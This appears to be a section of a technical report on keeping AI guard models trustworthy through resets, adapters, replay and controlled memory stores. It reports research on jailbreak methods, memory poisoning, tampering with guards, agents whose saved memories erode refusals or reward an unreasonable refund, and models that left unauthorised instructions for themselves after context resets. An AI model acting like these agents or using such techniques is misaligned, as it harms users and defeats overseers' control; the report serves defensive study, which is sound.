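In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier started with five kinds of object and learned five more at a time until it knew 100. At first it did better than a classifier retrained from scratch at each step, but it fell behind after 40 kinds of object and finished with 5% lower accuracy. The old images stayed in the training data, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap. The researchers closed it without a full restart by continually resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units.

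The closest experiment to resetting a model and keeping its data comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that save past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. These agents can learn too much from their first experiences. In an extreme case, a simulated four-legged robot trained 100,000 times on its first 100 data points and still hadn't recovered after almost a million more data points.

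Nikishin and colleagues gave a failing agent's buffer of saved experience to a fresh agent, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. They then reset agents at regular intervals, wiping either the last layers or the whole network but keeping the buffer. Average scores on simulated movement tasks rose from 501 to 656 for one type of agent and from 569 to 762 for another. The resets were 200,000 steps apart, and performance dropped after each one but often recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

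This suggests that an AI defender that has learned to behave badly may still have collected good data. For example, a guard that has gradually started blocking mortgage questions can still have an accurate archive of attacks. But these agents faced no adversary, and the resets gave them random weights instead of an approved baseline.

Later work suggests that loss of plasticity is a weak reason to restart a guard model every few weeks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on one language after another and regularly tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at it, but the larger ones took longer. The trend implies that a billion-parameter model would show the first signs after about 1.8 trillion tokens (words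 or pieces of words), far more than a guard's updates contain. They also found the effect in models trained on a steady mixture of languages. A base model may therefore lose some plasticity during its original training, and resetting a guard to that base wouldn't restore it.

Narrow training may slow later learning sooner. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical text. The models were then slower to learn other subjects, such as mathematics and programming, but not slower to learn more medical text. Restoring only the output layer to its original state recovered part of the lost ability. If each of a guard's updates contained 4,000 records of 500 tokens, the guard would reach 100 million tokens after 50 updates, or about seven months at the rate Sangfor encounters new threats.

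Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks lose much less plasticity when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly. Many new jailbreaks are variations on old ones, which is closer to gradual change, and training on old and new attacks together also makes the change less abrupt. For most guards, then, plasticity loss is a weaker reason to restart than getting rid of drift and tampering or being able to remove bad data completely.

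### Bad records in the archive

A restart resets the weights but trains the new model on the same archive, so a false or mislabelled record affects every later version. Sangfor's system could also multiply a mistake, because it turns 30 examples into 4,000 records. The agents that write those records and the agents that check them rely on the same staff description of the threat. If staff define the boundary between harmful and harmless incorrectly, the checks will probably enforce the error.

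Attackers may try to exploit this by sending a guard dozens of strange but harmless messages, hoping that the software will report them as a new threat and the guard will learn to block similar ones. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm every threat, partly to make the system hard to poison. This check takes two hours per round, but a team should be slow to automate it.

The model in service also affects its successor, because its errors determine which new records are kept. If the team is restarting because it suspects tampering, it can use an older version to select the records or keep the whole batch. In two Sangfor tests, keeping everything gave F1 scores of 97.32 and 98.46, close to the 98.61 and 98.44 for the selected records.

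Once someone has found a bad batch, the team can remove its influence by deleting it and retraining from the baseline. If the team instead kept training the existing model, the weights would still reflect the bad batch.

The bank could use retraining to find out why its guard started blocking mortgage questions. Suppose the archive contains a batch from March, when the guard learned about the half-finished tables, and one from April, when it learned about fake invoices. The team trains one model without the March batch and another without the April batch, then tests both on the mortgage questions. If only the model without the April batch answers correctly, something in that batch is causing the trouble. If both models still block the questions, the fault may lie in older data, or either batch alone may be enough to cause it. If both answer correctly, the problem may come from the combination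 of the two batches. Each test takes a few hours of computing but little staff time, and the guard in service can stay unchanged during the search.

### Storage, privacy and computing costs

Stored text takes little space. Sangfor's 200,000 original records would take up 400 megabytes at two kilobytes each. Malware archives are far larger, and the AV-TEST Institute counts about 450,000 new samples a day, according to Rahman and colleagues.

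Privacy can be a harder limit. The bank's transcripts may contain customers' names and account details, and the law may require the bank to delete them after a fixed time. In *MalCL*, Park, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate artificial data resembling old malware samples, then used this data in later training instead of stored samples. The detector averaged 55% accuracy in sorting Windows malware into 100 families. That was far better than earlier methods of the same kind, but Rahman and colleagues got 68% in a similar test by keeping just 100 real samples.

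A bank can replace the personal details in each transcript with made-up ones and keep the part that made the attack work. It could also generate training records from a short description and a few cleaned examples, much as Sangfor does. The team should check that the cleaned attacks still work against the old baseline, because editing can remove what made them work.

Computing costs depend mostly on the model's size and how far back the team restarts. Sangfor's six-hour training run uses 48 processor-hours. It needs so little computing because the base model is already trained on language and only has to be trained for the guard's job. Dohare and colleagues note that training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars each time. A team with a large model should therefore restart from a pretrained base or an approved baseline, and it may need to combine several new threats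 into one round of retraining.

### The hours before the new version is ready

If nobody suspects tampering, the old guard can stay in service while its replacement trains, so the restart doesn't expose the service to old attacks. The new attack may keep working for another 16 to 24 hours, but a temporary rule in the threat store could block at least close copies of it.

If the team thinks someone has tampered with the guard, it may have to take the guard out of service at once and use the baseline until the new version is ready. With all the data already in the archive, preparing the new version takes about six hours of training plus time for tests. In the earlier example, where a reset let through 12 more attacks a day, six hours would mean three extra attacks, compared with 24 for a two-day recovery. In the interval model, this smaller loss makes more frequent resets worthwhile.

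The team can shorten the wait by saving a signed copy of the weights with each release, along with the exact list of records used to train them. If tampering occurs after the release, the saved copy is still clean and can go into service within minutes. The team then needs to retrain from the baseline only when it no longer trusts any recent copy, or when it has to remove records that those copies learned from.

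## Updating the model without a full reset

Retraining from the baseline gives a clean model, but it takes hours and needs a complete archive. If nobody suspects tampering, a team can instead keep training the deployed guard on new attacks while limiting how far its weights or answers move from those of a trusted reference version. The team can also put all the new learning into a removable adapter.

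### A separate pull on each weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which helps a network learn a second task without overwriting the first. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for one of them. The sum runs over every weight.
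- L_B(θ) is the loss on the new task alone, such as this month's attacks.
- θ*ᵢ is the value that weight i had after training on the old task.
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on weight i.
- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

The penalty works like a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. To find Fᵢ, the team runs the model on the old task, measures how fast the log-probability of its answers changes as weight i changes, and averages the squares of these rates. After that, the team no longer needs the old data, which could help a bank that has to delete its transcripts.

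The formula comes from Bayes' rule. What was learned about the weights from the old data becomes the starting assumption for the new data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate that assumption with a bell curve centered on each weight's old value. Taking the negative logarithm of that curve gives a penalty that grows with the square of the weight's distance from its old value.

They tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier patterns. Pulling every weight equally toward its old value reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning new patterns properly. With EWC, the network learned many patterns in a row and its errors grew only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*,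 found much less forgetting with EWC but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

### How much new learning a pull allows

An invented model with a single weight, w, shows the cost of a pull. The reference sits at 0, and the new attack would be best handled at 1. Training minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½kw²

where k is the strength of the pull. The slope is (w − 1) + kw, which is zero at

w = 1/(1 + k)

| Strength of pull, k | Final weight | Share of the adaptation kept |
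|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | All |
| 1 | 0.5 | Half |
| 9 | 0.1 | A tenth |
| 99 | 0.01 | A hundredth |

As k grows without limit, the weight moves back toward 0. If the reference is the baseline, an ever stronger pull therefore approaches a full reset.

EWC can do better than this when a model has more weights than it needs. Suppose two weights, a and b, only have to add up to 1 to stop the new attack, and the old task depends on a alone. An equal pull of 9 on both leaves each at 1/11, so their sum is only 18% of what is needed. EWC would pull only on a, so training can keep a at 0 and move b to 1, which stops the attack without affecting the old task. But if stopping the new attack requires changing a, there is still a tradeoff between the two tasks.

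The version the guard is pulled towards matters as much as the strength of the pull. If the guard is tied to the baseline with k = 9, it never gets more than a tenth of the way to the new setting, however long it trains. That limits threat knowledge as much as it limits drift. If the guard is always tied to its previous version instead, each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so it has gone 52% of the way after seven updates and 90% after 22. A steady push in the wrong direction, such as a stream of misguided complaints about false alarms, would move it just as far, so tying it to the previous version slows drift but doesn't stop it.

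EWC is also a poor remedy for tampering. A hidden change that affects only a few rare inputs may depend on weights that look unimportant on ordinary data. EWC would hardly pull those weights back toward their original values, whereas a full reset restores every weight.

### A penalty on changed answers

Chatbot developers often limit changes in a model's answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns which responses people prefer, and training then raises the chatbot's score. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes the aim as getting the highest reward without drifting too far from the model that entered this stage. The usual objective is to maximise

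E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and r(x, y) is the reward. E means an average over prompts and, for the reward, over responses. π_θ(·|x) gives the current model's probability for each possible response, π_ref(·|x) gives the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

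KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the reference guard blocks a certain message 10% of the time. A new version that blocks it 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.04 on that message. One that blocks it 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76, about 40 times as much. The penalty therefore discourages reversals much more strongly than small adjustments.

If the old guard let an attack through, the team wants the updated guard to reverse that decision. When the training prompts are all new attacks, the penalty hinders this change and does little to protect other behaviour. A team could instead measure the divergence on cases the reference handles correctly, such as old attacks and ordinary mortgage questions.

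### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023) limits drift through repeated partial resets, without changing the training objective:

1. Train the model as usual, and keep a second copy whose weights are a running average of the model's weights.
2. At regular intervals, replace the model with the average.
3. Set the average back to the initial model and continue training.

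In the one-weight example, suppose the model has reached 1 and the average starts at 0. If the average moves 1% of the way towards the model at each step, it reaches 0.63 after 100 steps. The reset therefore moves the model from 1 to 0.63 instead of 0, so the model needs less training to get back to 1.

Noukhovitch and colleagues report higher reward with less drift on a small translation task, a task that rewards positive film reviews, and a technical chatbot built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), however, tested several ways to protect a model's older skills, including a moving-average method that it credits to Noukhovitch and colleagues, and found less favourable results. These methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better tradeoff than nearly all the others.

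Neither paper tested a defender, but the one-weight example suggests that a defender would relearn its team's saved attacks after each reset if the team kept training on them. A change that nothing in the training data reinforces would fade to 63% after one reset, 40% after two and 25% after three. Repeated resets could therefore gradually remove accidental drift, but they would be far too slow for tampering and wouldn't remove the effect of a bad record that stays in the training data.

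### Adapters that leave the base unchanged

The most common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, give its formula for one table of weights in the model:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ holds the original weights, which stay frozen. Training changes only B and A, two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, B could have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Together they would hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

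Removing BA restores the original weights exactly, provided nobody has merged the adapter into the base. The bank could train one adapter on the half-finished tables in March and a second on the fake invoices in April. If the model then handled mortgage questions badly, the bank could remove the April adapter and keep the March one. Removing the March adapter and keeping the April one would be riskier, because the April adapter was trained with the March one in place.

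An adapter leaves the stored base model unchanged, but it can still completely change the running model's behaviour. A team therefore has to test the base and adapter together.

### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapter to update a guard as new jailbreaks arrive. The guard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. A novelty detector represents each prompt as a list of numbers taken from one of the guard's last layers, then measures how far that list is from the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe prompts in the training data. If it is far from both, the system trains the adapter on that prompt.

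Yang and colleagues made 1,050 jailbreaks with ten methods, including role-play templates, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The detector flagged 992 and missed 58. The researchers used only the flagged attacks to train and test the updates, so the results don't cover attacks that the detector misses. In deployment, those attacks wouldn't trigger an update, so an attacker who can make a jailbreak look like an ordinary question could keep using it.

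The detector's reported precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with 100,000 ordinary conversations a day would get about 3,500 false flags. The experiments updated the guard only on real attacks, so they can't show how training on false flags would affect it.

The guard learned quickly from attacks that the detector did flag. It trained on one prompt at a time and typically reached its best detection rate after two, though the slowest method took 38. Its F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts, which include both safe and plainly harmful requests, stayed at about 85%.

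Training all the weights instead of an adapter also stopped the new attacks, but the F1 score on ordinary prompts fell to 80%. A guard that blocked every one of these prompts would also score about 80%, because 640 were unsafe and 314 were safe. The fully retrained guard may have been blocking nearly everything, which could easily happen when every new training example is labeled "unsafe".

In another test, a single guard learned all ten methods one after another and blocked every test attack. But Yang and colleagues describe testing it on each method just after it learned that method, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the first method after learning the tenth.

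### Later guards against earlier attacks

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran old attacks on later versions of a guard. Over four rounds, an attacking agent refined its jailbreaks against the guard, and a defending agent turned the successful ones into new rules. The guard blocked none of the attacks at first and 45% of the newest ones in the last round. The average number of turns the attacker needed to break through rose from 1.5 to 11.1. Later versions also did better against attacks from earlier rounds and wrongly blocked very few harmless requests.

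RvB doesn't train any model, though, and new rules don't have to overwrite old ones. The result is therefore better evidence about keeping threat knowledge outside the guard's weights than about updating those weights safely. More than half of the newest attacks still worked in the final round.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, used replay to guard against forgetting in a system that protects industrial plants. An attacking program looks for ways to disrupt a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant. A group of three detectors then trains on what the attacker finds, in batches with this mix:

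| Training data | Share |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50% |
| New attacks | 20% |
| Altered copies of the new attacks | 10% |
| Attacks from earlier rounds | 20% |

The trained defender had an F1 score of 0.89 on a stealthy attack that the attacking program had discovered, compared with 0.65 for the original defender. It detected the attack in 210 seconds, while the original took more than 1,200 seconds and often missed it. The researchers did not run a test that removed only the old attacks from the training mix, so the contribution of replay is unknown. They also acknowledge that the main test used attacks the defender had trained on.

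If a fixed 20% of each training batch is set aside for old attacks, each earlier round gets a smaller part of that share as rounds accumulate. After ten earlier rounds of equal size, each round's attacks would make up only 2% of a batch. A team could give more space to the attacks that the latest version of the model has begun to miss.

### Preserving a model's safety training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods for preventing forgetting can keep a chatbot's refusals intact while it learns something else. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded suspicious. They then used adapters to train it on maths problems, film reviews or programming. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

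| Method | How it protects the old behaviour | Maths | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | Pulls important weights towards their old values | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Matches the safe model's internal output on the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Adjusts updates that would raise the loss on saved safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
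| Dark Experience Replay | Matches the safe model's saved outputs on saved safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Training on harmless maths problems undid most of the safety training, even though the main weights stayed frozen. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gave weak protection against this and also made it harder for the model to learn to program. The model solved 8.5% of programming problems with EWC, compared with 20.7% with ordinary training and 18.9% with Dark Experience Replay.

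Dark Experience Replay adds this term to the loss on the new data:

λ × E[‖f_θ(x) − z‖²]

Here x is a saved safety example, z is the list of the safe model's raw scores for possible next words, f_θ(x) is the current model's list, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over the saved examples. This also penalizes moving away from a reference model, but only on cases the team has chosen.

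This choice may help when some of the new data is malicious. When one in ten training examples taught the model to comply with a harmful request, 77–87% of harmful requests succeeded after ordinary training and 2–6% with Dark Experience Replay. On maths, the rate with Learning without Forgetting was 2.7%, but it rose to 55.6% when one in five examples was malicious, compared with 3.5% for Dark Experience Replay. Learning without Forgetting compares the two models on the incoming data, which an attacker can influence. Alssum and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty of copying a reference model on data very unlike its training data.

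The saved set can be small. In the maths test where one in ten examples was malicious, 2.3% of harmful requests succeeded when the saved set had 250 safety examples. With 50, about as many as the bank's transcripts, the rate was 3.5%. However, the protected model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

These tests measured whether a chatbot refused fixed harmful requests, which is easier than detecting attacks that change in response to the defence. The same method could use saved outputs from a guard's approved baseline to preserve what that baseline does well.

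### The dispute over a model's own outputs

Researchers disagree about why language models forget during fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to copy answers written by people or another model. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just produced. Several recent papers argue that on-policy training causes much less forgetting. One of them, *RL's Razor*, compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

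Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the reasoning. For a small update, the increase in loss on an old task is at most roughly

C × E[KL(π_new ‖ π_old)]

where π_new and π_old are the model after and before the update, E is an average over the old task's prompts, and C is a constant. Training on answers the model was already likely to give changes it little, which keeps this divergence small. In line with this, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the examples furthest from a safety-trained model's own predictions do most to push it back towards its earlier behaviour.

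Chen and colleagues apply the idea to replay. After each task, the current model answers saved prompts from earlier tasks. The system keeps the best answers and mixes them into the training data for the next task, whereas ordinary replay would use the original reference answers. They also tested self-distillation, in which a slowly changing copy of the model is given a worked example and guides the model word by word through its own attempt. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned eight tasks in a row, with replayed examples equal to 1% of each new task's data.

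| Method | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| With ordinary replay | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| With on-policy replay | 65.5 | −2.3 |

The model forgot least with self-distillation but learned some tasks poorly, especially summarising meetings. On-policy replay had the best overall score. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best, the model forgot more than with ordinary replay, so an answer isn't useful for replay just because the model wrote it.

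Hu and colleagues found similar benefits from on-policy training in models that control simulated robot arms. The models learned tasks one after another using adapters and reinforcement learning, and they forgot almost nothing even without added protection against forgetting. Adding EWC for protection mainly made them learn less. On one set of tasks, the final success rate was 66.1% with EWC and 81.2% without it. The models forgot significantly more when the researchers removed the adapters, the on-policy training or the large pretrained model.

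Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from choosing training settings only for performance on the new task. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they taught a Qwen model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by about 1 point but preserved 9 points more of its earlier abilities.

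They then chose settings for supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks.

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task, in points | Loss of earlier abilities, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry questions | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
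| US bar exam questions | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam questions | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 when the loss of earlier abilities was limited to 3 points. On-policy training thus has an advantage on some tasks, and it works well across a wider range of learning rates. But badly chosen settings can make supervised training look much worse than it is. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate for all their methods, so careful tuning might narrow the gaps in their results too.

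### What this means for a defender

Chen and colleagues' method could be useful for a guard that writes out its reasoning, as Sangfor's does. The guard could produce new justifications for old attacks, and the team could replay those with the correct verdict. The method matters less for a guard that only outputs "allow" or "block", because the correct verdict is the same word regardless of its source.

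On-policy training is particularly weak on new attacks because the guard's own answer is usually wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward the occasional correct answer, but it provides little training signal if the guard never blocks the attack. Self-distillation partly avoids this by giving the guiding copy a correct example. Leaving out the examples the guard predicts least well doesn't solve the problem, since those are often the attacks it most needs to learn.

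A guard that has drifted or been tampered with may also reproduce the fault in its own outputs. Keeping only outputs with correct verdicts removes the errors that the saved cases reveal, but not a hidden weakness that none of them triggers. The approved baseline is a safer source of answers for attacks it already handled, but the team needs labels checked by staff for attacks discovered since then.

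The findings of Joshi and colleagues suggest that, before adopting a more complicated method, most teams can train their guard at several learning rates and test each version on both new and old attacks. The researchers found that neither how far the weights moved nor the loss on the new task revealed severe forgetting, so teams have to test the old attacks directly. A simple search found good settings after trying four combinations instead of 21.

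They also found that three tests of earlier abilities were enough to choose the same settings as all nine, because the abilities tended to decline together. A defender shouldn't rely on this shortcut, since an attacker needs only one family of attack that the model has become worse at detecting. If an update leaves detection unchanged for nine of ten equally common attack families but lowers it by 20 points for the tenth, the average falls by only 2 points. The team should therefore set a limit on the loss for each family as well as for the average.

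## How stored memories can change a defender's behaviour

A team can avoid the risks of further training by freezing the defender's weights and putting all new threat knowledge in a memory store. But the defender's values may still change. Experiments with AI agents show that adding memories to a model's input can greatly weaken its refusals.

### Memories of harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent went through three rounds of fixing software bugs and wrote down strategies for later tasks. The researchers then used the RedCode tests to ask it for harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its prompt. Without them, it refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused 54.4% of the requests, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded.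 In the other 25% of cases, the agent didn't refuse, but its output didn't count as a successful attack.

Nobody had attacked the agent, and its memories came from ordinary programming work. The agent was already running on its original weights, so restoring them would have changed nothing, but deleting the stored strategies would have brought the refusals back.

This result came from one agent on one set of tests, and the longer prompt might have caused some of the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked both points in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and saved what the agents learned. On each new task, the agent received the three most relevant memories. Attack success rose for all seven models on all three sets of safety tests, by 6–14 percentage points on BrowserART, which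 asks agents to do harmful things in a web browser, 2–7 points on a second web test and 3–12 points in the household.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length on five of the seven models by removing the memories and padding the system instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Equally long prompt, no memories |
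|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The padding had little effect, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. In the household tests, the longer prompt even lowered attack success for two of the five models.

Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out an action, and the agent followed them when it should have stopped. Instructions for lighting something, for example, are harmless in one household task and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. The agents didn't recover as they gained experience, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

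Part of the increase reflects greater skill rather than greater willingness. In up to 17% of the BrowserART cases and 18–39% of the household cases, the memories mainly fixed formatting errors that had previously made the agent fail at the harmful task. This distinction has limited importance for a team running a defender, because the harm is the same either way.

The size of the effect varies a lot. In *TAME* (2026), Cheng, Hu and colleagues scored agents on safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness before and after the agents built up memories from harmless work in science, maths, tool use or programming. With ReasoningBank, one of the two memory systems that Zhao and colleagues used, the overall score fell in all four areas for both models tested, by between 0.2 points (GPT-5.2 after programming) and 17.7 points (GPT-5.2 after tool use). With a different memory system, scores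 in science rose by six to seven points. Because the overall score combines several qualities, it could stay steady even if an agent refused less often.

None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may be less affected. Even so, a team can't assume that a defender with frozen weights will keep behaving as it did when they approved it.

### When one memory is enough

A defender's behaviour can change abruptly when it learns from memories. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. When the researchers instead had models train themselves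 on data the models had generated, safety declined gradually.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past successes pointed towards a bad decision. In one, a medical agent had memories of getting good feedback for calming patients. When a patient reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. On average, seven leading models chose a harmful response in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memories. The cases were deliberately tempting, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

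A guard that saves customers' ratings could fail in the same way, and a team that tests monthly could miss the failure for weeks. The team should therefore rerun its saved attacks whenever a batch of new entries goes into the store, as it would after updating the weights.

### Threat rules and task experience

The memories in these experiments mostly recorded how to complete tasks. A threat store records what to block, so it may make a defender refuse too much rather than too little.

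In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from a mixture of harmless tasks and 50 harmful ones, and controlled what the agents remembered about the harmful tasks. When the memories showed the agents completing the harmful tasks, attacks succeeded more and more often. The rise was much smaller when the memories included refusals, even if they also included completed harmful tasks. But agents with memories of refusals completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

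The threat stores that Le, Choi and their colleagues tested fit this pattern, stopping many attacks but sometimes making the defender refuse legitimate work. The evidence therefore suggests that over-blocking is the more likely problem for a guard whose store contains only rules about what to block. No result here suggests that such rules would make a guard accept more attacks.

Few real stores would be that simple, though. Membrane and SafeHarbor also store exemptions. A defender that works as an agent may save notes on how it investigated an alert or restarted a server, much like the memories that Shao and Zhao studied. Someone who wants such a defender to act quickly will also want it to remember how it acted before. In a store with both kinds of entry, the overall effect could be in either direction and could differ between types of request.

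Keeping the defender's threat rules separate from its work notes should help. The defender could search only the rules when it decides whether to block something, and search the notes only after that decision. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that it would remove much of the pressure to act.

Running the saved attacks with the store switched off can also reveal entries that make the guard more permissive. Suppose the bank's guard blocks 700 of 1,000 saved attacks with the store off and 930 with it on. If the guard blocks 15 of the attacks only when the store is off (negative flips), some entry is probably causing the guard to allow them when the store is on.

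### How poisoning works

An attacker can poison the memory store by getting the system to save a misleading entry, so that the defender later retrieves and follows it. The entry could come from a document the defender reads, a tool's output, user feedback or another defender that shares the store. Like any other bad record, it survives a reset that keeps the store.

A poisoned entry can mislead without containing an obvious lie. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which most misleading entries were largely accurate but left out a warning or overstated a conclusion. For example, an agent might remember several people saying that coffee cured their headaches, but nothing about how much is safe. The researchers tested nine models on 108 questions about subjects such as health, finance and privacy. They asked three related questions in a row, and the agent's answer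 went into its memory after each one.

Three of the models also answered the questions without any memory. In the first round, the share of harmful answers was much lower:

| Model | No memory | Memory with misleading entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% |

Xie and colleagues also tested agents on 83 office tasks in which tools returned sensitive or misleading information. Memory made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B failed 78.3% of the tasks without memory and 77.1% with it, while Qwen3-Next-80B failed 77.1% without memory and 78.3% with it. Because the agents failed most of the tasks even without memory, these failure rates are weak evidence about poisoned memory.

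Harmful answers increased more when a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 49% of the first questions. By the third question, the rate was 59% without this feedback and 78% with it. An attacker who can't write to a memory store directly may still influence it by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

A defender can also write the bad entry itself. OpenAI has reported that some of its models left unauthorised instructions in summaries they would read after a context reset. Researchers have found that misaligned goals can pass through memory to successor models. If a team replaces a model it no longer trusts, the misaligned goals may therefore persist if the replacement reads the old model's notes.

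### Warnings to the model

The simplest protection is to tell the model not to trust its memories too much. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. But attacks still succeeded about twenty times as often as they had without memories. The same instruction lowered harmful responses in the 40 written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

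In Xie and colleagues' tests, a safety instruction reduced harmful answers in the first round from an average of 76.2% to 55.5%, but it had almost no effect in the office tasks.

Cheng and colleagues' system, TAME, instead attaches a specific warning to each memory. A language model writes the warning about the risks of reusing that memory, and the agent sees it whenever it retrieves the memory. Removing the warnings lowered the agent's trustworthiness score by 0.7 points after one set of science problems and didn't change it after another set. TAME also lowers the priority of memories that contributed to failed tasks, but removing this feature as well lowered the score by at most another 0.9 points.

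Letting the agent correct its memories worked better than the safety instruction. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for rewriting misleading entries before answering. With biased feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful answers to the third question fell from 80% to 30% with the tool, and to 66% with the safety instruction. The agents could also search the web in these question tests, so the tool wasn't the only difference. In the office tasks, where they had only the correction tool, the same model's failure rate fell from 85.5% to 74.7%.

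A defender that can correct its threat store can also damage it, through drift, tampering or a persuasive message from an attacker. It would be safer for the defender to propose corrections and for something else to decide whether to accept them.

### Who may write to the store

A guard needs to read its threat store for every request but rarely needs to write to it directly. The team can give the guard read-only access and let a separate service make the changes. Customers' messages, tool outputs and the guard's own conclusions would then go into a queue as evidence, and each would have to pass a check before it could become a rule.

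Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) use a similar separation in *Ouroboros*, a coding agent that rewrites its own software. People can talk to it through public channels and suggest changes, but their messages can't directly run commands, restart the agent or edit its identity files. The operators assign work, choose models and set budgets through a separate, authenticated channel.

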